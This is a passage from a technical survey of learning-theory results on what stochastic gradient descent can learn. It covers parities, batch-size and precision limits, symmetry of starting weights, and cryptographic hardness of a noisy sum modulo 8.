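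The two thresholds come from comparing ρ with how much one sample shifts a batch average, about 1/b, and how much that average varies by chance between batches, about 1/√b.

| Batch size (ρ = 1/1024) | Shift from one sample | Chance variation | Power of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10ρ | 102ρ | can simulate any sample-based learner |
| 10,000 | 0.1ρ | 10ρ | unknown |
| 4 billion | below a millionth of ρ | 0.016ρ | no stronger than statistical queries |

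In a batch of 100 samples, each sample visibly changes the rounded average gradient. With four billion samples, rounding hides the variation between batches and leaves the population mean, which an SQ oracle also supplies. At batch sizes in between, the rounded average varies by chance from batch to batch, but no single sample visibly changes it. SGD in this range is at least as strong as an SQ learner and at most as strong as a sample-based one, and Abbe and colleagues leave open where it falls between the two.

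Half-precision numbers, a common format in training, have ten binary digits after the point for values between 1 and 2. Their spacing is finer for smaller values, so a fixed ρ describes real hardware only roughly.

### Extracting a sample from a batch average

A precise enough average over a batch can reveal individual samples. Suppose the learner can estimate what fraction of a batch of b samples has some property. The true fraction is a multiple of 1/b, so if the estimate is off by less than 1/(2b), rounding it to the nearest multiple gives the exact fraction, and so the exact count. For example, an estimate of 0.2338 from a batch of 100 means that 23 samples have the property.

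Abbe and colleagues turn such counts into a sample by building it up one bit at a time. Write each sample as a string, with the label first and the input bits after it. The learner keeps a prefix, which is empty at the start. From each new batch it obtains the number of samples that begin with the prefix and, for every later position, the number that begin with the prefix and have a 1 in that position. There are three possible outcomes:

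- If no sample matches the prefix, the learner tries again with the next batch.
- If exactly one matches, every later count is 0 or 1, and together these counts spell out the rest of that sample.
- If several match, the learner adds a 0 or a 1 to the prefix, at random and in proportion to the counts, and moves on to the next batch.

For example, suppose each input has three bits and each batch has four samples. In the first batch, three of the four labels are 1, so the learner picks label 1 with probability 3/4. Suppose it does. In the second batch, two samples have label 1 and one of those has first bit 1, so the learner picks 0 as the first bit with probability 1/2. Suppose it does this too. In the third batch, only one sample has label 1 and first bit 0. Its remaining bits are 1 and 0, so the learner copies them and produces the input 010 with label 1.

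The pieces come from different batches, but the result has exactly the distribution of a real sample, because each bit appears with the right probability given the bits before it. The expected number of batches is at most 10(d + 1) for any distribution, and it can be much lower. With uniformly random bits and batches of 100, the search takes about nine batches on average, since each added bit halves the expected number of matches.

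All the counts in a round must come from the same batch. Yang showed that a learner whose yes-or-no queries each get their own batch cannot simulate every sample-based method, even with exact answers. A gradient avoids this limitation because it has one entry per weight, all computed from the same batch.

It remains to make a gradient compute counts. Let the labels be 0 and 1, let the loss be ½(f(x) − y)², and let Φ(x) be a list of yes-or-no properties of the input, coded as 1 and 0. Take the model

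f(x) = 1 − w·Φ(x), starting at w = 0.

The model starts by predicting 1 everywhere, so only samples with label 0 contribute to the gradient, which is minus the batch average of (1 − y)Φ(x). After one step of size 1, each weight equals the fraction of the batch that has label 0 and the corresponding property. A model that starts by predicting 0 does the same for label 1. The full construction alternates between the two kinds of query, and a set of "clock" weights tracks which query comes next and keeps the others inactive. Converting to these queries loses some accuracy, so the theorem requires ρ below 1/(8b), although an error of 1/(2b) would be acceptable for the counts alone.

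The neural-network version uses an activation function with five linear pieces. The middle piece is flat, which stops rounding errors from slowly moving the weights that should stay fixed. The more familiar ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, would also work if the designer could freeze some of the weights.

### The cost in steps and samples

To simulate a learner that uses m samples, the proof allows 20m(d + 1)/δ steps. For the parity of 50 bits with m = 60 and δ = 0.01, that is 6.1 million steps, or 612 million samples with batches of 100. This bound is very loose because its factor of 1/δ comes from Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of a long run only crudely. The expected number of steps is at most 61,200. The bound on steps does not improve as batches grow, so larger batches only raise the sample count.

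Full-batch gradient descent needs much less data because it reuses the same m samples at every step. The simulation works if ρ is below 1/(8m). Because the counts always refer to the same samples, the learner can sort them into a tree. It counts how many strings begin with 1, which also gives the number that begin with 0, then splits each group by the next bit, and so on. After at most 2m(d + 1) steps it has the entire data set, without extra samples or any chance of failure. For 60 samples of 50 bits, that is 6,120 steps. At ρ = 1/1024, full-batch descent can handle up to 127 samples, enough for parities of more than 100 bits.

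| Learning a random parity of 50 bits | Steps | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination run directly | none | 60 |
| One-sample SGD, network of Abbe and Sandon | about 103 | about 103 |
| SGD with b = 100, model of Abbe and colleagues, δ = 0.01 | 6.1 million allowed | 612 million allowed |
| Full-batch descent, model of Abbe and colleagues | 6,120 | 60 |
| Noisy descent on the population loss, any network, s/(ηR) = 0.001 | at least 1.1 billion | about 10¹⁵ by the noise heuristic |

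The theorem that limits full-batch descent to the power of statistical queries is weaker than the one for fresh batches, because it requires m to exceed a constant times TP·log(1/ρ)/ρ². TP is outside the logarithm because each query depends on earlier answers about the same data, so the proof has to cover every query the run might make. With TP equal to a billion and ρ = 1/1024, the requirement is about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples times the constant. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether full-batch descent at a fixed precision could still simulate every sample-based learner by using a larger model or more steps.

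### The barrier to general lower bounds

These simulations make it very hard to prove that SGD fails. Suppose someone proved, without unproven assumptions, that one-sample SGD cannot learn a certain family in polynomially many steps on any polynomial-size network, with any starting weights that a polynomial-time program can compute. Then no polynomial-time algorithm could learn the family from samples, because SGD could simulate any such algorithm on one of these networks.

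For some families this is easy to prove, because the samples contain too little information. The interesting families are those whose targets are all computable by small circuits. There are at most about 2^(s log s) circuits with s gates, up to a constant in the exponent. As with parities, a counting argument shows that on the order of s log s samples are enough to ensure that any circuit of this size that fits them all also predicts new labels well. Finding such a circuit is an NP problem, since checking a proposed circuit against the samples is quick. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the circuit and so learn the family. The lower bound for SGD would therefore prove that P and NP are different. Zhao notes more generally that strong unconditional lower bounds against SGD would imply major separations between complexity classes.

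Limits on SGD are easier to prove if we assume that secure cryptography exists. Some efficiently computable functions then cannot be learned by any polynomial-time learner, and so not by SGD on any network.

Researchers who want unconditional results have to restrict SGD. The bounds for noisy gradient descent and for large batches at low precision do this by hiding the individual samples. Other results restrict the network, as Barzilai and Shamir do with a quantity called the gradient condition number. Still others restrict the starting weights. Abbe and colleagues think that even mild restrictions on the starting weights may be enough to change what SGD can learn. They cite a result by Malach and others that requiring the network's output to be close to zero at the start can significantly change what gradient training can learn. They also warn against treating the simulations as an explanation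 of why deep learning works, since the networks in them look nothing like those that people train.

### The claim that no architecture can learn parity

*The subset parity learning problem*, a LessWrong post of January 2025, makes a stronger claim about parity. It describes a game in which one player secretly picks a random subset of the input bits. The other then commits to a polynomial-size network and a training scheme, which can be SGD on the cross-entropy loss with "any choice of batch size, update step, initialization protocol". The network is then trained on samples of the subset's parity. According to the post, the chance of getting above 51 per cent accuracy is exponentially small whatever the second player chooses.

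This claim is false as stated. The second player can choose Abbe and Sandon's network with a batch size of one. Its starting weights do not depend on the subset, and SGD trains it to an accuracy that approaches 100 per cent as d grows. The second player can also win with the model of Abbe and colleagues, using somewhat larger batches and fine enough arithmetic.

The post uses the cross-entropy loss and the theorems use the squared loss, but this probably makes no difference. With labels 0 and 1 and the network's output held at 10, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output is 0.99995 for label 0 and −0.00005 for label 1. This nearly matches the on-off pattern the simulation uses to pick out samples with one label.

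The post's error is in its treatment of noise. It splits each gradient into one component per subset and models the components for the wrong subsets as random noise that hides the component for the right one. In a small batch, this supposed noise contains the bits and labels of the samples, and a suitable network can extract them. The author concedes near the end that the argument uses only two facts about SGD, that it has some noise and that its updates depend on averages over samples. A batch of one involves no averaging, and when the batch size b is below 1/(8ρ), the samples can still be recovered from the average.

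The author also recalls people saying that some new architecture seems to solve parity, and takes this as a sign of how little they trust proofs. Those people were literally right, since Abbe and Sandon had published such an architecture in 2020. The post's conclusion does hold for noisy gradient descent on the population loss, and for SGD whose batches are large enough relative to its precision. It is still a conjecture for one-sample SGD on an ordinary network, although drawing the starting weights independently from one symmetric distribution at least prevents the designer from building in the elimination circuit.

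## Parity of all the bits, and the choice of starting weights

The parity of all 50 bits is one known function, so a statistical-query learner can output it without any queries, and the lower bounds for parities of random subsets don't apply. Yet ordinary networks fail to learn it, as in Abbe and Sandon's experiment with grids of 169 black and white squares. The explanation must therefore involve the network, and the distribution of its starting weights matters a great deal. If the first-layer weights start at random values of +1 or −1, a two-layer network can learn the full parity in one step of gradient descent. If they start at Gaussian values, the same kind of network provably needs exponentially many steps, at least under a simplified loss.

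### Equivariant training

Ng's 2004 paper *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* had already shown that symmetry in a learning algorithm can increase the number of samples it needs. The paper studies learning when most input features are irrelevant. Logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights needs a number of samples that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. That penalty favours weights along the coordinate axes. An algorithm that behaves the same way after any rotation of the inputs has no such preference, and Ng proved a lower bound on the samples it needs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that this bound applies to fully connected networks trained with SGD, which can need a number of samples proportional to d where some other algorithm needs a constant number. They use the same symmetry to prove limits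 on computation.

Training is equivariant under a group G of transformations if, for every g in G, applying g to every training input and to each new input before prediction leaves the distribution of the predictor unchanged. For example, ordinary training is equivariant under reorderings and sign flips.

Fully connected networks have this property because their first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If Q is the matrix that reorders the bits, then W(Qx) = (WQ)x, so a network with weights W treats the reordered data exactly as a network with weights WQ treats the original data. Since Q is orthogonal, gradient steps preserve this match, and training on the reordered data from W is equivalent to training on the original data from WQ. If the entries of W are independent draws from one distribution, W and WQ have the same distribution, so reordering the bits in both the training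 and test data does not change the distribution of the trained network's predictions. The same holds for sign flips if the distribution is symmetric about zero, and for all rotations if it is also Gaussian.

The symmetry is a property of the training procedure, so reordering the input can still change the trained network's output. Training is also equivariant under shifts for convolutional networks that wrap around at the edges, and under reorderings of the tokens for transformers without position information.

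If an equivariant procedure learns a function f, it learns f(g(x)) equally well for every g in the group. These functions form the orbit of f, so a lower bound for learning the whole orbit is also a lower bound for learning f with such a procedure.

### G-alignment

A large orbit is hard to learn only if its members differ enough from one another. Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure this with the G-alignment, which is the largest average squared correlation that any single function h can have with the orbit:

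A = max_h E_g (E_x f(g(x))·h(x))²,

where h has mean square 1 and g is a random element of G. They prove a bound on noisy gradient descent for any equivariant network whose input distribution G leaves unchanged. The chance that T steps bring the mean squared error more than ε below that of always predicting zero is at most

(ηR/2s)·√(TA) + A/ε.

The proof follows the coin-flip comparison for random parities, except that the uninformative run uses all-zero labels. The gradients of the two runs differ by E[f(g(x))·G(x)], where G(x) is the clipped list of derivatives. Each entry of this difference is the correlation of a transformed target with a function that does not depend on g, so by the definition of A, the squared length of the difference, averaged over g, is at most A·R². The rest of the calculation is the same, with A in place of 2^(−d). The term A/ε accounts for the chance that the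 zero-label run ends at a good predictor. The theorem also allows baselines other than zero, as long as the symmetry leaves them unchanged, which is useful for the staircase functions discussed later.

Reordering the input bits can turn a parity of k out of d bits into any other k-bit parity, so by Parseval's identity A is exactly 1/C(d,k), where C(d,k) is the number of such parities. Sign flips change a parity only by an overall sign, so they do not lower A. If the A/ε term is small, the bound implies that the probability of success stays below 1/2 before T = (s/ηR)²/A steps.

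| Bits in the parity, out of 50 | Parities of that size | Alignment A | Steps, s/(ηR) = 1 | Steps, s/(ηR) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 19,600 | no limit |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| 47 | 19,600 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 19,600 | no limit |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

The theorem does not show that the full parity is hard to learn, because reordering the input bits leaves this function unchanged. Gaussian starting weights add symmetry under all rotations, but the theorem requires a symmetry that preserves the input distribution, and rotating a string of ±1 values usually gives a point that is no longer such a string.

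For more complicated targets, A may be hard to calculate, but it is at most the square root of the orbit's cross-predictability, which can be estimated by sampling. If the estimate is small, that is numerical evidence that no equivariant network of any size can learn the function efficiently with noisy gradient descent. The bound is loose, giving 1/140 instead of 1/19,600 for three-bit parities.

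### Which functions networks can weakly learn

The theorem leads to a complete description of weak learning by fully connected networks. Here weak learning means that, with probability at least 9/10, the trained network's squared error is below that of predicting zero by at least one over a polynomial in d. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that some fully connected network with independent, symmetric starting weights can do this efficiently exactly when the target has a Fourier coefficient of at least d^(−C), for some constant C, on a set of at most C bits or at least d − C bits.

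One function that fails the condition depends only on the number of inputs equal to +1. It is 0 if that number is even, 1 if it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and −1 if it leaves remainder 3. Reordering the bits leaves the function unchanged, so symmetry under reorderings gives no bound, just as with the full parity. Flipping the signs of random inputs does give a bound, because each of the function's 2^d Fourier coefficients is at most 2^(−d/2) in size. Its alignment is therefore at most 2^(−d), the value for a random parity of unknown size. For 50 bits with s/(ηR) = 0.001, the bound is again about a billion steps, even though the function is fixed and explicit. The full parity also depends only on the same count, but sign flips just multiply it by +1 or −1.

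A similar result holds for inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere and Gaussian starting weights. Spherical harmonics take the place of parities, and each has a degree, like a polynomial. A fully connected network can weakly learn a target efficiently exactly when a noticeable part of the target has bounded degree. The alignment is the largest value, over all degrees l, of the squared size of the target's degree-l part divided by the number of independent harmonics of degree l. In 50 dimensions there are 22,050 harmonics of degree 3 and about 61 billion of degree 10. The number keeps growing with the degree, so nothing on the sphere corresponds to the easy parities of nearly all the bits.

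In both settings, two-layer networks can weakly learn every function that deeper fully connected networks can. Weak learning requires only a small improvement over a trivial predictor, so depth could still matter for turning that improvement into an accurate predictor. The condition also guarantees only that some activation function and some symmetric starting distribution work. For the full parity, that distribution sets each weight to +1 or −1.

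### Why weights of plus or minus one work

Suppose a neuron has 50 weights, each +1 or −1, and let m be the number of positions where the weights w and the input x have opposite signs. The neuron's weighted sum is w·x = 50 − 2m. The product of all the wᵢxᵢ is (−1)ᵐ, so w·x determines the parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on w. As the sum goes through its possible values (−50, −48, …, 50), the parity alternates. If the neuron responds only when the sum is zero, it responds to about 11 per cent of inputs, all with the same parity.

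Abbe and Boix-Adserà used neurons of this kind, but their proof guarantees only a very small improvement on the full parity. With 50 bits, it requires a width of about 4 × 10¹⁵ and guarantees that one step reduces the squared error by about 4 × 10⁻³¹. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network with ordinary activation functions can reach perfect accuracy.

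In their main construction, the first-layer weights are random signs and stay fixed. The output weights start at zero and train on the correlation loss, −y·f(x). This loss rewards outputs with the same sign as the label and has no squared term. After one exact gradient step, neuron i's output weight is η times the neuron's correlation with the parity. That correlation is χ(wᵢ)·Δ, where χ is the full parity and Δ is the correlation for a neuron whose weights are all +1. The network's output on an input x is then

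ηΔ·Σᵢ χ(wᵢ)·σ(wᵢ·x + c).

For any fixed x, the products of the weights with the input bits are random signs, so each term χ(wᵢ)σ(wᵢ·x + c) averages Δ·χ(x) over the random weights. The sum over M neurons therefore has mean ηMΔ²χ(x), which has the correct sign. If K is the largest value a neuron can output, the sum's random variation is of order ηΔK√M. For the sign to be right on all 2^d inputs at once, M must be of order d·K²/Δ².

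For the full parity, Δ² is of order 1/d. An ordinary ReLU neuron can output up to about d, so the argument requires on the order of d⁴ neurons. If the activation stops rising at 5, on the order of d² neurons are enough. With 50 bits, no bias, and an activation that stops rising at 1, Δ is 0.056, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 25,000 neurons give a 99 per cent chance of classifying all 2⁵⁰ inputs correctly.

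With sampled gradients, training takes on the order of (K/Δ)⁴·(d + log M) steps at any batch size. For the clipped activation this is about d³ steps, and so about d³ samples with one sample per batch. The paper also covers training both layers with the hinge loss, where the network reaches an error of ε within poly(d)/ε steps. Parities that leave out a constant number a of the bits are also learnable, with about d^(4 + 2⌈a/2⌉) ReLU neurons.

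In an experiment, d² neurons with the clipped activation were enough for perfect accuracy, but d² ordinary ReLU neurons were not. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues suspect that d³ or d^3.5 ReLU neurons would be enough, rather than the d⁴ in their proof.

### Why Gaussian weights fail

With Gaussian weights, the weighted sum no longer determines the parity, and inputs of both parities mix at nearly every value of the sum. To turn this into a lower bound for a single function, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues define the initial gradient alignment as the expected squared length, over the random starting weights, of the difference between the population gradients for true labels and for coin-flip labels. The definition doesn't require a family of targets or any symmetry of the inputs, so it applies to any fixed function with values ±1.

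Under the correlation loss, coin-flip labels give a gradient of exactly zero. The comparison run is therefore a random walk made of the starting weights plus the accumulated noise. If the gradient alignment is at most ε at the starting weights, and stays so when Gaussian noise of any size up to the walk's total is added, the accuracy after T steps is at most

½ + (η/2s)·T·√ε.

The condition is easy to check when the starting weights are Gaussian. The walk's weights remain Gaussian with a larger spread, and multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. A small alignment at the start is therefore enough to control the whole walk.

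For two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and parities of at least d/2 bits, the alignment is exponentially small in d. Noisy gradient descent then beats guessing by at most an exponentially small margin, unless the width, the number of steps, the learning rate or the precision of the gradients is exponential in d.

Shoshani and Shamir, in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for a fixed parity of any subset S, with a bound that depends on the size of S instead of d. They use the same loss but call it linear loss. A key step concerns the correlation between the parity and a neuron that outputs 1 if w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. If all its weights are equal, the neuron takes a majority vote, and its correlation with a large parity can be considerable, such as 0.028 for the full parity of 201 bits. With Gaussian weights, the mean squared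 correlation is below 6·exp(−|S|/4), which puts the typical correlation for all 201 bits below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

They prove this bound by writing the squared correlation as an average over two independent inputs, x and y. The chance that a Gaussian w puts both on the positive side depends only on the angle between them, and this chance can be written as a power series in x·y/d. After multiplying by the parities of x and y, every power below |S| averages to zero, because a lower power cannot involve all the bits of S. The remaining terms are exponentially small.

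The gradient is still large at some points, such as weights that are equal on S and zero elsewhere. Shoshani and Shamir deal with these by comparing the real run with one that replaces every very small gradient with zero. The altered run is a Gaussian random walk until it reaches a region with large gradients, which it is very unlikely to do.

The theorem has explicit constants. If a network of 1,000 neurons is trained for a million steps on the full parity of 1,500 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for both the starting weights and the noise, then with overwhelming probability its loss stays within 10⁻³⁶ of zero. A perfect network would have a loss of −1. In experiments, training already fails at a few dozen bits, where the theorem does not apply, so the constants are probably far from the best possible.

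Both proofs depend on the choice of loss. With the squared loss, the gradient includes a term from the network's own output, which changes the weights even when the labels carry no information. For one ReLU neuron, this term shrinks the weights equally in all directions, so their distribution stays nearly symmetric and the proof still works. Shoshani and Shamir show that one neuron could reach a squared error of 1 − 1/(8|S|²) for even |S| of at least 4, while the error under gradient descent stays exponentially close to 1. With several neurons, the term depends on how they interact, and the squared-loss case remains open, as does SGD without added noise.

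In the proofs, the difficulty comes from gradients that are almost zero, and a result about a different model suggests that flat regions can be an obstacle even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine the inputs in stages along a tree. Such a network can represent the full parity of d bits exactly, and no spurious local minimum of minimum norm obstructs learning it. From a point that represents a half-learned parity, a path of decreasing loss exists, but it has order at least d/2, which means roughly that moving a small distance t along it reduces the loss by at most about t^(d/2). For 50 bits and t = 0.1, that is 10⁻²⁵.

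*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) proves lower bounds for a fixed target that is not a parity. The bounds apply to weak learning of the Möbius function by fully connected networks trained with noisy gradient descent. The function is 0 for whole numbers divisible by a square above 1. For other whole numbers, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd.

### Between the two kinds of starting weights

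Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues also start from weights of ±1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation λ, all scaled by the same factor. They prove that training learns the full parity if λ is at most a constant times 1/d, and that it fails if λ is above some fixed constant. The range in between is open.

We roughly estimate that the change happens near λ = 1/√d. Neighbouring values of the ±1 sum differ by 2 and have opposite parity, while the noise shifts the sum by about λ√d. Once that shift is comparable to this gap of 2, inputs of opposite parity begin to mix. For 50 bits, 1/√d is about 0.14.

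The experiments are consistent with this estimate but too coarse to confirm it. They used ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 neurons, the hinge loss, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.01, with seven random seeds for each setting. At 50 bits, accuracy fell as λ rose, but networks still learned somewhat at λ = 0.1 and 0.2. At 100, 150 and 200 bits, they did not learn at these values. Accuracy fell with λ both when every step used fresh samples and when the data set was fixed.

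Two other simple starting distributions also failed. One set a fraction of the ±1 weights to zero, and the other drew weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2. A neuron with a zero weight ignores one of the bits, so at the start it has no correlation with the parity of all the bits. With weights of both sizes, flipping one bit can change the sum by 2 or by 4, so the sum no longer determines the parity. Adding noise to the ±1 weights made no noticeable difference for parities of three or five bits out of 50, where the main difficulty is finding the relevant bits.

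The success of ±1 weights therefore looks like a special case, because they make every neuron's sum encode the function that the network has to learn. Nachum and Yehudayoff had shown earlier that starting all first-layer weights at 1 also works, but this loses the sign symmetry.

### Symmetry in the architecture

Many networks compute functions with a particular symmetry, whatever their weights. For example, a graph neural network can give the same answer however the nodes of a graph are numbered. If the target is known to have the same symmetry, using such a network leaves far fewer candidate functions. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is not enough, in general, to make learning easy.

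Their simplest theorem covers all yes-or-no functions on n bits that are unchanged by a given symmetry group. With a constant tolerance, the number of statistical queries needed is roughly the number of classes of equivalent inputs. Under all reorderings of 50 bits, two inputs are equivalent if they have the same number of ones, so there are only 51 classes. The lower bound is then about 6τ², which is less than one query. This family contains the full parity, which is therefore easy to learn for a network that receives only the number of ones. Under cyclic shifts, each class has at most 50 inputs, and the lower bound is about 10¹³·τ² queries. Cyclic symmetry reduces the bound by a factor of only about 50, which makes little difference with 2⁵⁰ inputs.

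Learning can remain hard even when the targets are small symmetric networks. Kiani and colleagues construct graph networks in which each node gathers information from its neighbours once, and a small network then processes the result. These networks can compute parities of the degree counts, meaning how many nodes have no neighbours, one neighbour, and so on. Learning this family on random graphs takes a number of statistical queries that is exponential in a power of the number of nodes. A similar bound holds for correlational queries and one-layer convolutional networks. Unlike the fixed-parity theorems, these results are about families of functions, so they don't limit how quickly a network can learn any one symmetric function.

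They also trained networks on small examples. A graph network with three graph layers, followed by a two-layer ReLU network, could not fit even its 225 training graphs of 15 nodes each. A similar convolutional network with 50 inputs fitted its 500 training samples but predicted new ones badly.

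## A noisy sum modulo 8, and cryptographic assumptions

The unconditional limits on ordinary networks do not cover plain SGD, because its updates expose individual samples. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that if learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem from cryptography, is hard, then plain SGD on a fully connected network fails on one fixed, simple function. The function is the sum of the input bits, written as +1 and −1, modulo 8.

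The inputs are uniform over all 2^d strings of signs. Each label is the remainder, a whole number from 0 to 7, plus independent Gaussian noise whose standard deviation γ can be any positive constant. The theorem is that if LPN is hard, SGD cannot train any fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights to a mean squared error of 0.0001, measured against the noiseless remainder, in polynomial time. A sum of d signs is even when d is even and odd when d is odd, so only four remainders occur, and always predicting their average gives an error of about 5.

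The result also holds for other starting distributions, provided the first-layer weights are drawn independently from one distribution symmetric about zero. The later layers can have any structure and any starting weights that do not depend on the first layer's. Circuits like those of Abbe and Sandon would not help if placed after such a first layer.

### Learning parity with noise

In learning parity with noise (LPN), each label is the parity of a hidden subset S of the d input bits, flipped at random with probability p < 1/2. The task is to predict the parity of S on a new input. The difficulty is only computational, because few samples are enough to determine S. At p = 0.1, each label carries about 0.53 bits of information, so identifying 50 unknown bits takes roughly 94 samples plus a small margin.

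Abbe and Boix-Adserà use a variant in which the label is +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise, and S contains half of the bits, rounded down. They assume that no polynomial-size circuits solve it. They state the assumption for circuits because the network and its starting distribution may be chosen separately for each d.

A short argument turns this into a limit on SGD. Because training is equivariant under reorderings of the bits, a network that learns the parity of the first half of the bits from noisy labels can learn the parity of any half, which is the noisy parity problem. The modulo-8 sum needs a longer argument because reordering the bits leaves it unchanged.

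### A parity inside the sum

Suppose someone chooses a secret sign sᵢ for each position and multiplies every input by these signs, leaving the labels alone. Training from symmetric weights is equivariant under sign flips, so the network predicts equally well on the altered data. A network that learns the plain sum modulo 8 can therefore learn

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_d x_d (mod 8)

for every choice of signs, without knowing them. A learner without this symmetry could skip the data and just add up the inputs.

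Now write xᵢ = 1 − 2aᵢ and sᵢ = 1 − 2cᵢ, where aᵢ and cᵢ are bits. Each product expands as

xᵢsᵢ = 1 − 2aᵢ − 2cᵢ + 4aᵢcᵢ.

Let A be the number of −1s in the input, C the number of −1s among the secret signs, and N the number of positions where both are −1. The sum is then

d − 2A − 2C + 4N.

Modulo 8, the last term is 0 if N is even and 4 if N is odd. N counts the ones among the bits aᵢ in the hidden set where cᵢ = 1, so its parity is the parity of a hidden subset of the bits. Everything else in the label is either visible in the input or the same for all samples.

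With four bits and secret signs (−1, −1, +1, +1), the input (+1, −1, −1, +1) has A = 2 and N = 1, so the sum is 0. The input (−1, −1, +1, +1) also has A = 2, but N = 2, so the sum is 4. Modulo 4, the term 4N would vanish, and the label would depend only on the parity of all the bits.

### Carrying the noise across

To finish the reduction, someone holding noisy parity samples has to turn them into samples of the secretly flipped sum, noise included. Let χ be +1 if N is even and −1 if it is odd. The holder has z, which is χ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation γ/2. Since 4N and 2 − 2χ agree modulo 8, the noiseless label is

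u − 2χ (mod 8), with u = d − 2A − 2C + 2 (mod 8).

The holder can compute u because the hidden set has a known size, and doubling z doubles its noise to exactly γ. The problem is the wrap-around modulo 8. If u = 0, the label should be 6 when χ = +1 and 2 when χ = −1, but u − 2z is centred on −2 and 2 respectively. Correcting −2 to 6 means adding 8 only when χ = +1, and the holder doesn't know χ.

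The fix is to use 4 + 2z instead, which is centred on 6 and 2. The two possible labels always lie 4 apart somewhere between 0 and 7, and Gaussian noise is symmetric, so a formula of this kind exists for every u:

| u | Label given to the network |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 or 5 | u − 2z |
| 0 or 1 | u + 4 + 2z |
| 6 or 7 | u − 4 + 2z |

The holder trains the network on these labels, evaluates it on a new input, rounds the output and solves for χ. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, rounding to the nearest integer gives the wrong label on at most 4 inputs in 10,000, while the argument needs only 9 correct answers in 10. Since the possible labels are 2 apart, rounding to the nearest label would reach that accuracy even with a mean squared error of 0.1, so the theorem's threshold is stricter than necessary.

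### Gaussian noise and flipped labels

The argument depends on label noise. Without it, Gaussian elimination on slightly more than d samples recovers the secret signs, so the symmetry alone does not make the problem computationally hard. An ordinary network might still fail on clean labels, but LPN would not explain the failure.

Gaussian noise also leaves some labels almost clean, because the sign of z is less likely to be wrong when |z| is large. Take γ = 1, so that z has noise with standard deviation ½, and 10,000 input bits. About 16 per cent of samples have |z| above 1.5, and only about two in a million of those have the wrong sign. So 63,000 samples yield about 10,000 such equations, which are all correct with 98 per cent probability and can be solved by ordinary elimination. At this noise level the problem is easy at any realistic size.

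The theorem still holds because it concerns growth in d. As d increases, more labels have to be right at once, so the cut-off must rise, and the number of samples this filtering needs grows roughly like d^(γ² ln d/32), ignoring a factor that is a fixed power of d. This eventually exceeds every polynomial in d but stays far below 2^d, so the reduction cannot yield an exponential lower bound with Gaussian label noise.

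The nearly clean labels also explain the form of the assumption. Abbe and Boix-Adserà derive the hardness of the Gaussian version from ordinary LPN with a randomised rule that turns each flipped ±1 label into one distributed almost exactly like ±1 plus Gaussian noise. The rule works only if flips are about as rare as errors among the most extreme Gaussian labels in the data set. They must therefore assume that LPN is hard at flip rates that shrink like exp(−C√(log d)) for every constant C, which is slower than any negative power of d.

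Ordinary LPN also allows a hidden subset of any size. The reduction handles this by appending d random bits to every input and multiplying the label by the parity of the first r of them, which adds r bits to the hidden subset. For one value of r, the subset has exactly d of the 2d bits. The reduction finds this value by trying every r and testing the results on spare samples.

### How far the limit reaches

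The proof uses the fact that training treats sign flips alike and runs in polynomial time, so it also covers mini-batches, repeated passes over a fixed data set, full-batch descent, and the optimisers Adam and AdaGrad, which adapt the step size for each weight. It does not require added noise or rounded gradients in any of these cases.

The theorem limits total computation, so in one-pass SGD on a network of polynomial size, both steps and samples must grow faster than any polynomial. When training reuses its data, the sample count can stay low, and the theorem then limits the number of steps. With γ = 1, around 60 samples are enough in principle to determine the secret signs for 50 bits.

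A network that learned the function quickly would be an attack on LPN. A fast attack on LPN would remove the reason for believing that no network can learn the function quickly, but it would not show that one can.

For noisy gradient descent, the alignment bound gives a limit on the same target with no assumption at all. For even d, the label splits as

3 ± (parity of all the bits) ± 2g,

where g takes the values ±1 and has 2^d Fourier coefficients, all of size 2^(−d/2). The mean squared error of 5 is thus 1 from the full parity and 4 from g. A network starting from weights of ±1 should be able to learn the full-parity part. To bound the rest, use only flips of an even number of signs, which leave the full parity unchanged, and take the constant plus the full parity as the baseline. The alignment of what remains is 8/2^d. For 50 bits and s/(ηR) = 0.001, noisy gradient descent has less than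 an even chance of getting noticeably below an error of 4 before about 140 million steps.

This bound is stronger than the theorem about SGD in that it requires no assumption and rules out any real progress on g, whereas the theorem, as stated, excludes only nearly perfect learning. Its weakness is that it is the same with or without label noise, because the noise averages out of the population gradient. With clean labels, elimination needs only about 60 samples. A statistical-query bound has the same weakness, because it avoids assumptions only by denying the learner access to individual samples. The LPN argument allows that access, but it gives a lower bound only where the known methods that use individual samples also fail.

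It also requires a target whose symmetric versions conceal a hard problem, which excludes the parity of all the bits.

### Shamir's result for whitened data

Shamir (2018), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, had already combined symmetry with a hardness assumption, using a larger group of transformations. His target is a small network that sums n neurons of the form max(0, wᵢ·x) and caps the total at 1. The weight vectors wᵢ are fixed in advance and linearly independent, and n grows slightly faster than log d.

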